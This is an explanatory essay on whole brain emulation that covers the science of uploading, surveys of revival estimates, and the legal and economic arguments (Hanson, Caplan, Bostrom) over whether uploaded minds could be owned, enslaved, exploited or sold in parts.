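# Could uploaded people be owned, exploited or sold in parts? Property and personhood rights for emulated human minds

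## What is an upload, and how near is the technology?

An upload is a running or runnable computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Neuroscientists usually call the technology "whole brain emulation", and the economist Robin Hanson, who has imagined an economy staffed by uploads, shortens the phrase to "em". The idea assumes that a person's memories and character depend on how the brain's cells connect and act on one another. If so, a program that reproduced those connections and interactions closely enough should have the person's memories and behave as the person would have. Nobody has yet emulated a human or a mouse, and attempts to emulate a worm with 302 neurons have so far fallen short.

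The law has treated programs and people as different kinds of thing. A company may copy, rent out, sell or delete a program, but not a person. An upload could arguably count as both, which is why philosophers and lawyers have begun to ask who, if anyone, could own one.

### From brain to program

Making an upload would take three steps: scanning the brain, building a model from the scan, and running the model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes all three in technical detail.

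Researchers currently scan the brains of dead animals. They fix the tissue with chemicals to preserve its structure, remove the brain and cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick. They then photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram.

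The second step turns the diagram into a computer program. The modeller gives each neuron a rule for responding to its inputs. Under the simplest common rule, "integrate and fire", a neuron adds up the signals it receives, fires once the total passes a threshold, and then starts counting again. More elaborate rules track the separate channels through which charged particles enter and leave the cell. The modeller must also set the strength of each synapse, but the diagram records which neurons connect and rather little about how strongly they act on each other. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore add a stage before the scan to record the living brain's activity, so that the modeller can tune the program until it fires as that brain did.

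In the third step, the computer repeatedly calculates each neuron's next state from the current state of its neighbours. Meanwhile, a simulated or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out the model's commands for movement. If the behaviour differs from the original's, something is missing from the model.

Scanning a brain in enough detail to upload it destroys the brain. Brain-wide scanners such as fMRI work on living people but cannot pick out single neurons, and electrodes reach at most a few thousand cells. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and others, who propose a "digital twin" that would keep the person alive. It would be assembled from MRI scans of that person, statistics about cell types and detailed maps of small pieces of fixed tissue. Most of its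 synapses would be estimated, so it would be closer to a general model of human brains, adjusted to fit one person. A full upload probably requires the original person to be dead, which would leave the person with the best reason to object to what a company does with the upload unable to do so.

### Scans, instances, backups and replicas

Suppose Ruth arranges for a firm to record her brain when she dies. Ruth is the *scanned person*. The *scan* is the stored recording, an inactive file from which the firm can start an upload. An *instance* is one running copy, with its own experiences (if it has any) from the moment it starts. The firm can start a second instance from the same scan. Both instances remember Ruth's wedding, but neither remembers what the other does after starting.

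Six months later the first instance has learned Portuguese, and the firm saves its current state as a backup. An instance restarted from the backup speaks Portuguese, while one restarted from the original scan has never studied it and believes it is still the day Ruth died. If the firm deletes the running instance on Friday and restores Thursday's backup, the restored instance has no memory of Friday. Whether the deleted instance has died or only lost a day depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers disagree about.

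If Ruth's daughter gave another firm her mother's letters and voice messages, and the firm trained a chatbot to talk like Ruth, the chatbot would be a *digital replica*, which is software that imitates a person's voice, looks or conversation from recordings without emulating the brain. Digital replicas are already on the market. Zanichelli and colleagues explain the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the patterns of the text and may capture the writer's style and opinions very well. But a diary holds far less information than its writer's brain, so when someone asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent a plausible answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. They call the diary model a *simulation* because it matches outputs, and use *emulation* for a system that does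 so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail.

The *host* is whoever controls the hardware that stores or runs an upload. In the example the host is the firm, but it could also be a family, a hospital or a thief. A *module* is a part of an emulated brain that performs some function, such as recognising faces, and that someone might separate from the rest.

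### What a host could do

Ruth's body gave her protections that nobody had to write into law. There was only one of her, she was in one place at a time, and she aged at the same rate as her employer. The host of an upload could change all of that. This assumes that most of what the brain does can in theory be reduced to computation, a view that Popular Science's *The Neuroscientist Who Wants To Upload Humanity To A Computer* attributes to the emulation researcher Randal Koene.

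*Copying* is easy because the host can duplicate the file without understanding the mind in it. *Pausing* is just as easy. The host can stop the program and resume it an hour or a century later, and the instance notices no gap unless its surroundings reveal one. *Deleting* takes one command, but it is final only if no scan or backup survives. *Speeding up* depends on hardware. A program isn't tied to the pace of living neurons, so on fast enough machines an instance could live through a week in an afternoon. But Zanichelli and colleagues find that today's computers strain to run even simplified mammal-scale models in real time. The bottleneck is memory and the speed of the links between processors.

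A host could *edit* an upload crudely from the first day by changing any number in the model. To remove one memory or strengthen one motive while leaving the rest alone, the host would have to know what each part of the brain contributes, and neuroscientists mostly do not know this. Copying could therefore arrive long before precise editing.

*Moving an upload across borders* looks practical, on rough arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a modelled mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At the same rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would fill 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which a 100-gigabit line could carry abroad in one to two and a half days. A faithful model might need much more detail per neuron, and nobody knows how much. The raw microscope images of the brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, about a million times as much, so a host changing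 countries would send only the model.

### Persons and property in law

A *legal person* is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. A human being is a *natural person*. An organisation that the law treats in this way, such as a company, is a *juristic person* and can own land, sue and owe money. Legal personhood is different from *moral status*, which a being has if its interests count for its own sake. A company is a legal person but, on most views, has no moral status. Many people would say that a dog has moral status but is not a legal person. Whether an upload would have moral status depends largely on whether it would be conscious, which nobody can currently establish.

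Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of powers over a thing, chiefly the powers to use it, exclude others from it and transfer it. Different people can hold different powers over the same thing. A tenant, for example, can use a flat that the landlord may sell. Similarly, a storage firm might have the power to keep strangers away from Ruth's scan but no power to start it, so the question "who owns the upload?" may have several answers. Some rights are *inalienable*, meaning that their holder cannot sell or sign them away. The usual example is the right not to be a slave.

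### The state of the science in 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The table, based mostly on their figures, shows how far brain emulation and neighbouring fields have progressed.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | Reproduce some behaviours in a simulated body |
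| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete maps of a female brain and of a male central nervous system | Predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | Roughly 100 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Imitate pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain | Show that computers can run networks approaching this size, with simplified neurons |

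People have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, but at $100 per neuron a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. A complete map of a mouse brain would come first, and the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, which gives the views of six researchers at the MIT brain-research institute, puts that 10 to 15 years away.

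With enough money and microscopes, researchers may eventually map the brain's wiring, but work on the worm suggests that a map is not enough. Davy Deng, a doctoral student, points out in the McGovern Institute article that nobody has managed to emulate the worm's brain activity from its wiring diagram, even though the diagram is tiny and well established. He concludes that a model also needs the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. The recordings are the scarcer of the two. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and in mice the best efforts reach about a million cells, or 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect neuron-by-neuron recordings of entire mammalian brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from small animals how structure determines activity, then inferring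 the activity of larger brains from structure alone. No one knows whether the inference will hold for humans. Some neuroscientists reject the whole enterprise. Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University told Air & Space Magazine's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space* that the brain "is not computable".

The most publicised advance of 2026 was a simulated fruit fly, shown in March by the start-up Eon Systems, that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, walked on and ate. The Decoder covered it under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, and the announcement circulated on the website Human Progress as *The first multi-behavior brain upload*. Eon's technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain model covers about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and uses simple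 integrate-and-fire rules. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory input from a virtual body to the model and reads commands back from a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a fly's brain to its body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs. The team set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body, and the simulated vision hardly influences what the fly does.

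Eon Systems acknowledges that its fly model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A human upload with the same gaps would have the scanned person's memories but form almost no new ones. Outside critics have so far said less about the model's faults than the company has. Braathen, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, read the post and doubted that the fly was a whole-brain emulation. Flies share routines such as feeding and grooming, so a model can reproduce them without capturing anything that one particular fly had learned, but an upload of a person would have to preserve what is particular to that person.

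Journalists still treat uploading as speculative. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (MIT Technology Review, October 2026) lists it alongside frozen brains and head transplants, and discusses what current research might be good for even if "cognitive immortality doesn't pan out".

### Preserved brains and expert guesses

Some people hope to have their brains preserved now and scanned later. In 2018 the start-up Nectome was taking refundable deposits of $10,000 for a future brain-storage service, and 25 people had paid, including Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* reported a lack of evidence that memories can be found in dead tissue. Fortune (2018) quoted the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, who had called the idea of reviving or simulating people from the frozen tissue that cryonics firms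 offer "an abjectly false hope". Since he said that, a method that combines chemical fixation with freezing has done better than freezing alone, winning prizes for preserving the fine structure of a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. No one has yet shown the same quality of preservation across a whole human brain.

That history comes from *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), which also reports a survey of what practitioners expect from biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them. Between April and June 2025, the researchers invited 46 people, found through their own networks and a conference, and 22 replied. Asked to assume that preservation organisations had survived and that technology had advanced as far as it would need to, respondents gave emulation, on average, a 62% chance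 of ever being technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier. They gave repair by molecular machines 53%, and more conventional repair of cells 23%. They also put the chance that even ideal preservation loses the essential information at 38%, and disagreed about whether an emulation would count as revival or as a copy. The 62% figure comes from a very small sample and assumes away the main practical obstacles. The researchers, several of whom work for preservation organisations, expect that practitioners are more optimistic than other scientists.

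Doctors were more sceptical. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 150 primary care doctors and 184 specialists in the US, conducted through Sermo, an online platform that verifies its members' registration. The survey described a patient whom a team had preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing the brain intact down to its synapses. It asked how probable it was that enough of the information behind memory and personality remained for revival to be possible, "even in the distant future", and the median answer was 25.5%. When asked more loosely whether preservation might allow some form of revival, 47.0% of the doctors found the idea implausible and 27.9% found it plausible.

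The scenario described a better-preserved brain than anyone has yet produced from a human patient, so the doctors' estimate for a real patient today should be even lower. It also did not specify the method of revival, so the estimate is a poor guide to uploading in particular. The law currently allows preservation to begin only after a declaration of death, and the delay damages the brain. For patients who have chosen assisted dying, 44.3% of the surveyed doctors would let the procedure start once the patient is unconscious but before the heart stops, and 28.8% would not.

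Neuroscientists fall between the two groups, though they too were asked a different question. *How likely is brain preservation to work*, an online essay by one of the survey's organisers, gives the number of respondents as 312. *What are memories made of?*, the paper that reports the results, gives a median estimate of 40% that someone could extract memories from a preserved brain, with opinions spread so widely that they may have formed two camps. The respondents also gave even odds of emulating a worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. On that timetable, a brain stored today would wait a century for its first chance to run, and the organisation storing it would have to last as long. The practitioners whom McKenzie and colleagues questioned estimated a 33% chance that such an organisation's failure would by itself ruin a preserved person's prospects.

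## Who would gain from exploiting an upload?

Uploads would be expensive to make, and whoever pays for one will probably want a return. Robin Hanson argues in unusual detail that the money might come from labour. A host could teach one upload a job and then copy that upload thousands of times. Whether the upload, the host or somebody else would profit depends on who controls the copying and how far wages fall.

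### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) starts from the premise that designing a mind from scratch might prove so hard that engineers learn to model small pieces of brain first. They could then move a human mind onto a computer without understanding how the mind works, much as a programmer can port an old program to a new machine without rewriting it. Employers would still need human minds, because no designed software could replace them, and uploads would be a new supply.

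He then imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which requires it to earn enough for some minimum standard of living. The copy may even start out in debt for the price of its hardware, provided that its wages would cover the repayments. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she keeps agreeing until the pay for contract law has dropped to the least she would accept. Other lawyers can't stop this by refusing to copy themselves, because a few willing uploads are enough. A large share of contract lawyers could end up as copies of one woman. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", since their copies would be most likely to repay.

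Human workers take about twenty years to raise and train, which normally keeps wages from collapsing when an economy grows. Uploads would remove that limit on the supply of workers. Hanson explained in *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) that their number could grow as fast as factories can make computers to run them.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that almost all wages should settle within about four times the cost of renting the hardware once about 1,000 scanned people have uploads competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful small adjustments to the uploads' minds. Talent would no longer earn much extra, because copies of the best lawyer would be as plentiful as copies of an average one. This passage, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, assumes that enough uploads are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised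 to keep their pay up. Uploads might well organise. In 1994 Hanson thought that some families of copies would limit their numbers to control prices, though this would fail if other families undercut them.

### A thousand copies of one lawyer

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that Ruth, the scanned person from the previous section, was a contract lawyer, and that legal work sells for $60 an hour when her upload starts work. Hardware and power for one instance cost $2 an hour. Each year the host or the upload spends $4 million on teaching one instance the latest law, then makes 1,000 copies of it, and each copy works 2,000 hours. Spread over those copies, training adds $2 to the cost of each hour. With only one copy it would add $2,000, which nobody would pay. An hour of work therefore costs $4 to produce and sells for $60, which leaves a surplus of $112 million in the first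 year.

Rival uploads then enter the market and drive down the wage. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave the resulting wage as the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads competing for the job. If the extra is $1 an hour, the wage falls to $2 + $2 + $1 = $5 an hour. The table assumes that customers keep buying two million hours a year.

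| Who controls the copying | While the work sells for $60 an hour | After rivals arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The upload owns itself | Ruth's copies keep $112 million | Customers save $110 million and the copies keep $2 million |
| A host owns the upload | The host keeps $112 million | Customers save $110 million and the host keeps $2 million, less the cost of control |
| Anyone may copy it | Whoever starts copies first makes a brief profit | The price falls to $2, customers save $116 million, and whoever paid for training loses $4 million |

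A self-owning copy earns $112,000 a year after expenses at first, but later only $2,000. The host in the second row collects the same sums and keeps all the money. When anyone may copy the file, competition between hosts pushes the price down to the cost of hardware. Nobody can then recover the cost of training, so the copies' knowledge of the law would soon go out of date.

In all three cases, most of the gain eventually goes to customers, but hardware makers and people who lend to uploads would also do well. In 1994 Hanson argued that ordinary people who owned shares in such businesses could stop working and still get richer. A human lawyer whose only asset was her training would lose nearly everything. Hanson told io9 that people without assets "may or may not get charity".

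The example leaves out rest. An instance that works for eight hours and then rests for sixteen uses three hours of hardware for every hour of work, so its hardware costs $6 per working hour and it loses money at a wage of $5. It could run more slowly, and so more cheaply, while resting. Or its host could end it after each shift and start a fresh copy the next morning, which would cut the hardware bill by two-thirds. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work in an upload economy, and thinks uploads would come to see being ended this way as choosing not to remember a task rather than as death. A self-owning upload would at least make that choice for itself, though under heavy pressure from the market, while a host that owned the upload could end it without its consent.

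### Would uploads be slaves?

Hanson doesn't rule out slavery, but he expects low wages to remove most of the profit from it. Suppose enslaved copies of Ruth do 10% less work than free ones, and guarding them costs 50 cents an hour. At the early price of $60 an hour, the host still makes a profit of $49.50 an hour. At $5, the lost work and the guarding together cost $1 an hour, which leaves no profit.

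Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks this is far too cheerful. In his 2016 critique of the book for Econlib, he asked why hosts wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics who never complain, and threaten them with pain. Employers today rarely hurt their workers, since the workers would quit, but an upload that cannot quit lacks that protection. Caplan pointed out that fear of execution motivated even Stalin's nuclear scientists.

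A month later, again on Econlib, Caplan explained why he predicted that "a large majority of ems are likely to be effectively slaves". He argued that most people would not regard uploads as human, so the law would not either. Humans would decide whose brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, and with no moral or legal barrier they would act in their own interest. The one selfish reason he sees for not enslaving a worker is that the owner can't tell how much the worker is capable of. Copying would solve that problem, because the owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, record what they achieve, and threaten all the others with pain unless they match it. He doubted that matters would improve later, because humans would have to give up more to treat uploads kindly as the number of uploads grew, and workers bred for docility would not rebel. Caplan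 doesn't find this prospect terrible, since he believes that uploads would not be conscious.

After reading about the economics of slavery, Hanson argued in *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that full control of uploads would rarely be worth the trouble because most of their jobs would be complex. Slave owners used full control, backed by the threat of pain, for work such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Domestic slaves and craftsmen often had some discretion and kept part of what they earned, because their owners needed them to pay attention and use judgment. Other owners let slaves choose their own jobs and collected a debt or a share of their income, or sold them their freedom outright. An investor in uploads could likewise recover the money through debt. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson added that uploads should resemble the few hundred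 most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates with torture.

The history in Hanson's review is shaky. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complained that some of the review's statements are wrong. Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, for example, but the 1860 census counted almost four million among the roughly twelve million people in the slave states, about a third. Slavery on that scale, in a profitable export industry, is harder to treat as a marginal way of organising work. It does fit his narrower claim that full control suits routine physical labour, which most uploads would not be doing.

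In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also argued that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. But a volunteer's expectations would bind nobody after the volunteer's death, and the file could pass to a new owner or a thief. Whether anyone can consent in advance on behalf of their copies is also a difficult question. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson made the larger concession that if the law allowed slavery and a host enslaved even one productive upload, copies of that upload could fill every job in which slavery was profitable, even if almost everyone else refused to be a slave.

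The speed of uploads gives Hanson a better argument. He expects a typical office upload to run about a thousand times faster than a human, so an upload whose owner checked on it once a day would live nearly three years between checks. Peter McCluskey made this point in a comment on Caplan's second post, and compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, where slavery worked badly. An owner could appoint other uploads as overseers, but would then have to trust them.

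The gap between wages and hardware costs also matters more than either man allowed. In a review of the book, *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor asked whether wages near subsistence would be 1% above it or 50%. With hardware at $2 an hour, the difference is between 2 cents and $1 an hour. Hanson's limit of four times the hardware cost would permit a wage of $8. A host with a million trained copies would then take in $12 billion a year above the hardware bill, enough to pay for a great deal of guarding.

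Hanson and Caplan disagree partly about what counts as slavery. An upload might owe money for its own hardware, hand over almost all it earns and face deletion if it stops paying. Hanson would call it indebted, while Caplan would call it "effectively" a slave. A reader of Overcoming Bias similarly objected that a person is a slave if someone else will kill them for refusing to work, and that an upload is in the same position if its hardware's owner will delete it for idleness, whatever the wage. Caplan is more persuasive about where uploads would start, since the law now gives them nothing. Hanson makes the better case that terror is a poor way to manage skilled workers, but a host could still keep their wages.

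### Could a minimum wage make things worse?

In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson warned against using a minimum wage to remedy low pay, citing history he took from the economist Paul Krugman. By 1300 serfdom had withered away across much of Europe, which was so crowded that free peasants would work for little more than their keep and landowners gained nothing by owning them. In Russia serfdom grew from the 16th century, when conquest opened up the steppe. Land became plentiful and workers scarce, so free workers could have demanded good wages, which gave landowners a reason to bind them to the land.

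Hanson applied the same reasoning to uploads. If running an upload costs $10 a year and the law or the market sets the wage at $100 a year, anyone who secretly runs a stolen copy makes $90 a year. To catch them, inspectors would have to examine every object that might contain a computer. He concluded that it would be safer to let wages fall until stealing an upload was hardly worth the effort. He also told io9 that places with high minimum wages would lose business to places without them.

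In Ruth's case, the thief would make $18 an hour after paying for hardware if the minimum wage were $20, compared with $3 at the market wage of $5. The thief does better than a lawful host at either wage because a stolen copy is already trained. Low wages would make theft less attractive but would not end it.

The argument proves less than Hanson wanted. Any gap between wages and costs makes slavery tempting, and in his own account the gap is widest at the beginning, before there are enough rivals to bring wages down. The first uploads would therefore be the most profitable to steal, even with no minimum wage. His remedy also protects uploads from secret slavery by keeping free uploads poor, and it depends on coercion being a cost. Another reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that if threats of torture did make uploads work harder, those who agreed to be threatened would outcompete the rest,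 and torture would persist at subsistence wages even without slave owners.

### Free copying and paid hosting in fiction

Two works of fiction show what these incentives might look like in practice. Sam Hughes, writing as qntm, published the short story *Lena* on his website in 2021. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, a brain scan that researchers make in 2031 of Miguel Acevedo, a young neurology graduate. At first Acevedo decides who may copy the scan. Then unauthorised copies spread, American courts rule that he has no right to control them, and his brain becomes the most widely copied in the world. The title alludes to a photograph of the model Lena Forsén, which image-processing researchers passed around for decades as a standard test picture.

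MMAcevedo is popular because researchers scanned Acevedo before anybody understood what happens to uploads. Most later uploads wake in terror, but MMAcevedo wakes up cheerful and eager to help with an experiment. Operators tell him that it is 2033 and that the original Acevedo is alive and well. If they give him menial work, the quality of his work drops after a few hundred hours and he eventually rebels, but an operator can always start again from the scan.

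Caplan and Hanson both neglected this method of control. Caplan's hosts rely on threats, and Hanson replied that threats spoil good work. The operators in *Lena* mostly don't need threats or wages, because they can restart a man at his most willing moment and lie to him. Nobody effectively owns MMAcevedo, so no owner makes a fortune from it. Everyone who runs it gets a small benefit, as in the third row of the table. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky describes such a world, where anyone who owns a server may run whomever they like on it, and he expects forced labour and abuse to follow.

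The business model is different in the Amazon comedy series *Upload*, which began in 2020. A company called Horizen scans dying people, keeps them in a virtual resort and bills their living relatives. The legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin analyse the series in JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*. Horizen can slow an upload down or delete it, depending on the plan and whether the customer has paid. The hero, Nathan, agrees to the terms while dying on a hospital trolley. His girlfriend holds the account, so she controls what he buys, wears and eats. Uploads may not take jobs, and Horizen owns whatever they create.

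Horizen can save money by slowing an upload down, because the running cost is roughly proportional to speed. At Ruth's invented rate of $2 an hour, a full-speed year would cost $17,520 and a year at one-tenth speed $1,752. Horizen's main income comes from relatives, however, and depends little on what an upload's work is worth. It can charge a daughter as much as she would pay to keep her father from being switched off, and if only Horizen can run his file, she can't switch to another company. Hanson expects wages to fall because workers can be copied without limit, but competition between workers doesn't help a customer who wants one particular person.

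### If AI gets there first

Hanson's argument about labour works only if uploads arrive before software that can do the same jobs. In *The Age of Em* he assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived, leaving a substantial period when uploads were the best workers available. He had told io9 that he based such estimates on asking veteran AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human level, and at that rate the rest would take two to four centuries.

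By 2026 this looks badly wrong. AI systems built without brain scans write working software, draft contracts and carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person hours, though they still make mistakes and need supervision, especially on long projects. No one has yet managed to emulate even a worm's brain. Hanson did suggest, in a footnote to the 1994 article, that the computers of the day might already be good enough for a slow AI version of the contract lawyer in his example.

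AI would ruin the market for uploads if it were cheaper at the jobs a host would give them, even if it could not match humans at everything. Uploads start at a disadvantage because they need so much memory. An AI model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes two terabytes, roughly a thousandth of the previous section's estimate for a human brain. Memory is only part of the cost of running either, but a host who wanted a contract checked would need a good reason to use an upload instead of an AI model.

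If AI could do an hour of Ruth's work for 50 cents, her upload would lose money at that price, because its hardware alone costs $2 an hour. Enslaving the upload would not help, since it would still need the same hardware. Uploads would then be in the position that Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes for human workers. Machines at first raise human wages by making people more productive, and later can lower them by taking over the jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives another reason why wages might fall below subsistence, which for an upload is the cost of its hardware. If the supply of artificial workers grows much faster than the supply of factories and other equipment, each extra worker adds less and less.

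Some demand for uploads' labour might remain. A company might want its own retired chief engineer, who remembers why the plant was built as it was, or clients might trust an upload of someone they knew more than an AI. But these jobs would go to a few particular people, not to large numbers of copies. Hanson has not given up the scenario, and presented it again at a brain emulation workshop in a talk recorded as Foresight Institute's *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023).

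Karnofsky thinks that capable AI could bring uploads much sooner by speeding up the science. In that case, uploads would arrive in a world that had little use for their work, and hosts would want them for other reasons.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with wages

*Research* is probably the most respectable of these reasons and could be the largest. Today, anyone who wants to know whether meditation helps people has to compare groups who also differ in many other ways. Karnofsky points out that with uploads, a researcher could compare copies of the same person, only one of whom meditates. A drug company, an advertiser or an interrogator would find such comparisons just as useful. AI could not easily replace these subjects, because the researcher wants to know how a human brain reacts. In 1994, Hanson warned that experimenters could combine drug-like changes to the mind, or even torture,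 with the ability to rerun a trial from the same starting point. He suspected that if this worked, someone would do it.

A thief who wants secrets needs only one copy. Hanson told io9 that someone who stole an upload could torture it for what it knew. The thief could also try flattery and, if that failed, restart the copy and try something else. The copy would not remember the earlier attempts. Passwords and business plans go out of date, so a fresh scan would be worth much more than an old one.

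*Extortion* requires even less, because in Hanson's view a credible threat to steal and torture a copy could by itself give someone great power. The victim might be a child, another instance, or the scanned person, if a future scanning method left that person alive. Hanson noted in 1994 that torturing an upload need not leave physical evidence. A family that paid the ransom could also never be sure that the blackmailer had deleted every copy.

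Horizen sells *companionship*. Cheap digital replicas would compete with uploads, and many grieving relatives might be content with a replica. Others would pay far more for an upload because they believed it really was their mother. Strangers could also buy an upload for the company of somebody who could not leave.

A host who profited from an upload's fame would have reason to keep copies scarce. Software can already imitate a singer's voice, so an upload of the singer would sell mainly because it was authentic, and a million authentic copies would be worth much less than one. The host would therefore guard the file closely, which might protect the upload from thieves while leaving it entirely under the host's control.

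Someone might also exploit an upload out of *cruelty*, without making a profit. Readers of Hanson's blog brought up *Surface Detail*, a novel by Iain M. Banks in which some societies run virtual hells for uploaded minds. A reader on Econlib imagined a religious group that obtained a copy of someone it considered a sinner and punished the copy forever. Low wages would not discourage such people, because they don't want the upload to work and would pay only for the hardware. In Hanson's account, cheap computers remove the profit from slavery, but they would also make it cheaper to run an upload just to torment it.

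## Could an upload be taken apart and sold in pieces?

Hanson's hosts want whole workers, but many buyers would need only part of one. A law firm could use Ruth's knowledge of contracts without her memories of her wedding, and a thief might want only her passwords. Selling an upload "for parts" might mean any of five things, and they require very different amounts of knowledge about the brain.

### Five ways to sell an upload

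The simplest way to sell an upload is to sell whole copies, which does not divide it. The buyer gets a file and permission to run it, as with any other program, and the seller does not need to understand the mind.

Using the upload to train other software is almost as simple. AI developers already "distil" models by training one to imitate another's answers, and they pay human experts to write examples. An instance of Ruth could answer legal questions all day while the host recorded her replies and the activity of every emulated neuron. The host would need a working upload but wouldn't have to understand how it works. A scan that nobody could run would be worth much less, because a wiring diagram doesn't show what a lawyer would say about a clause. The trained software would be closer to a digital replica than to an upload, and once it was good enough, the host would no longer need Ruth.

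Reading memories or secrets directly from the file is far harder, because nobody knows the code the brain uses to store them. Neuroscientists have marked the cells that were active while a mouse learned to fear one cage, then switched those cells on with light in another cage, and the mouse froze. They could trigger the memory, but they knew its content only because they had created it. After training on many hours of a person's brain scans, software can reconstruct the gist of a story from new scans taken while that person listens to it. But decoding what someone is hearing now is much easier than extracting a password they learned years ago. A thief with a working upload would do better to run a copy and question it.

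A host might instead cut Ruth down to a single-task worker by deleting whatever contract law doesn't need. Engineers prune artificial neural networks in a similar way, removing a large share of the connections and retraining what is left. The host could delete a region, test the copy on some contracts and go back to the original file if the copy failed. An obvious place to start would be the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement but contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. A few people have grown up without one and lived fairly ordinary lives, though they move and speak clumsily. If the cost of hardware followed the number of neurons, removing Ruth's cerebellum would save $1.60 of the $2 an hour it costs to run her. The real saving would be smaller, because most of those neurons are tiny and have few connections. The cut might also make her a worse lawyer, since people who lose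 the cerebellum's function as adults can have trouble with planning and language.

Extracting a module, such as vision or language, demands the most knowledge. The seller must find where the function begins and ends and know what the signals crossing that boundary mean, or the buyer won't be able to give the module usable input or make use of its output. Nobody has done this with any animal's brain. Researchers have built models of parts of the mouse visual cortex that predict how its neurons will respond to a new film, but they fitted those models to recordings rather than extracting them from an emulated mouse.

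### Bostrom's market in modules

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a trade in modules in his essay "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) and again in chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his version, the uploads start taking themselves apart without an owner forcing them to.

If many uploads competed for work and each had to pay for its own hardware, an upload that occasionally needed arithmetic could keep the part of its brain that does sums, or it could hire a specialist arithmetic module for a few seconds. The specialist would be better at the job, because its makers could copy the best arithmetic module as often as they liked. It would also be cheaper, because nobody would pay for it while it sat idle. The same reasoning applies to putting thoughts into words, and eventually to managing money and making decisions. Bostrom compared uploads that insisted on doing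 everything themselves to people who knit their own cardigans. Such uploads might enjoy it, but they would produce less for each dollar of hardware and would gradually be outcompeted by those that bought services.

Small savings would matter a lot in such a market. After rivals arrived, Ruth's copies earned only $1 an hour above their costs. A competitor that saved 50 cents an hour by renting its eyesight could undercut them and still make a profit.

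*Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises Bostrom's view that minds could become less distinct as individuals as they outsource more of their thinking. In the long run they might not be conscious at all, if consciousness is not the most effective way to earn a wage. The modules might be too simple to feel anything, and a firm assembled from them might not have the kind of organisation that consciousness requires. Production would continue, perhaps faster than ever, in what Bostrom calls "a society of economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit".

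Bostrom presents this as a possibility without claiming it is likely. It would require competition so fierce that no one could remain inefficient. One participant in the reading group suggested that uploads with savings or a guaranteed income could go on doing their own arithmetic. Another replied that the less efficient groups would have to defend their resources indefinitely against the more efficient ones, and doubted that anyone knows how to arrange that.

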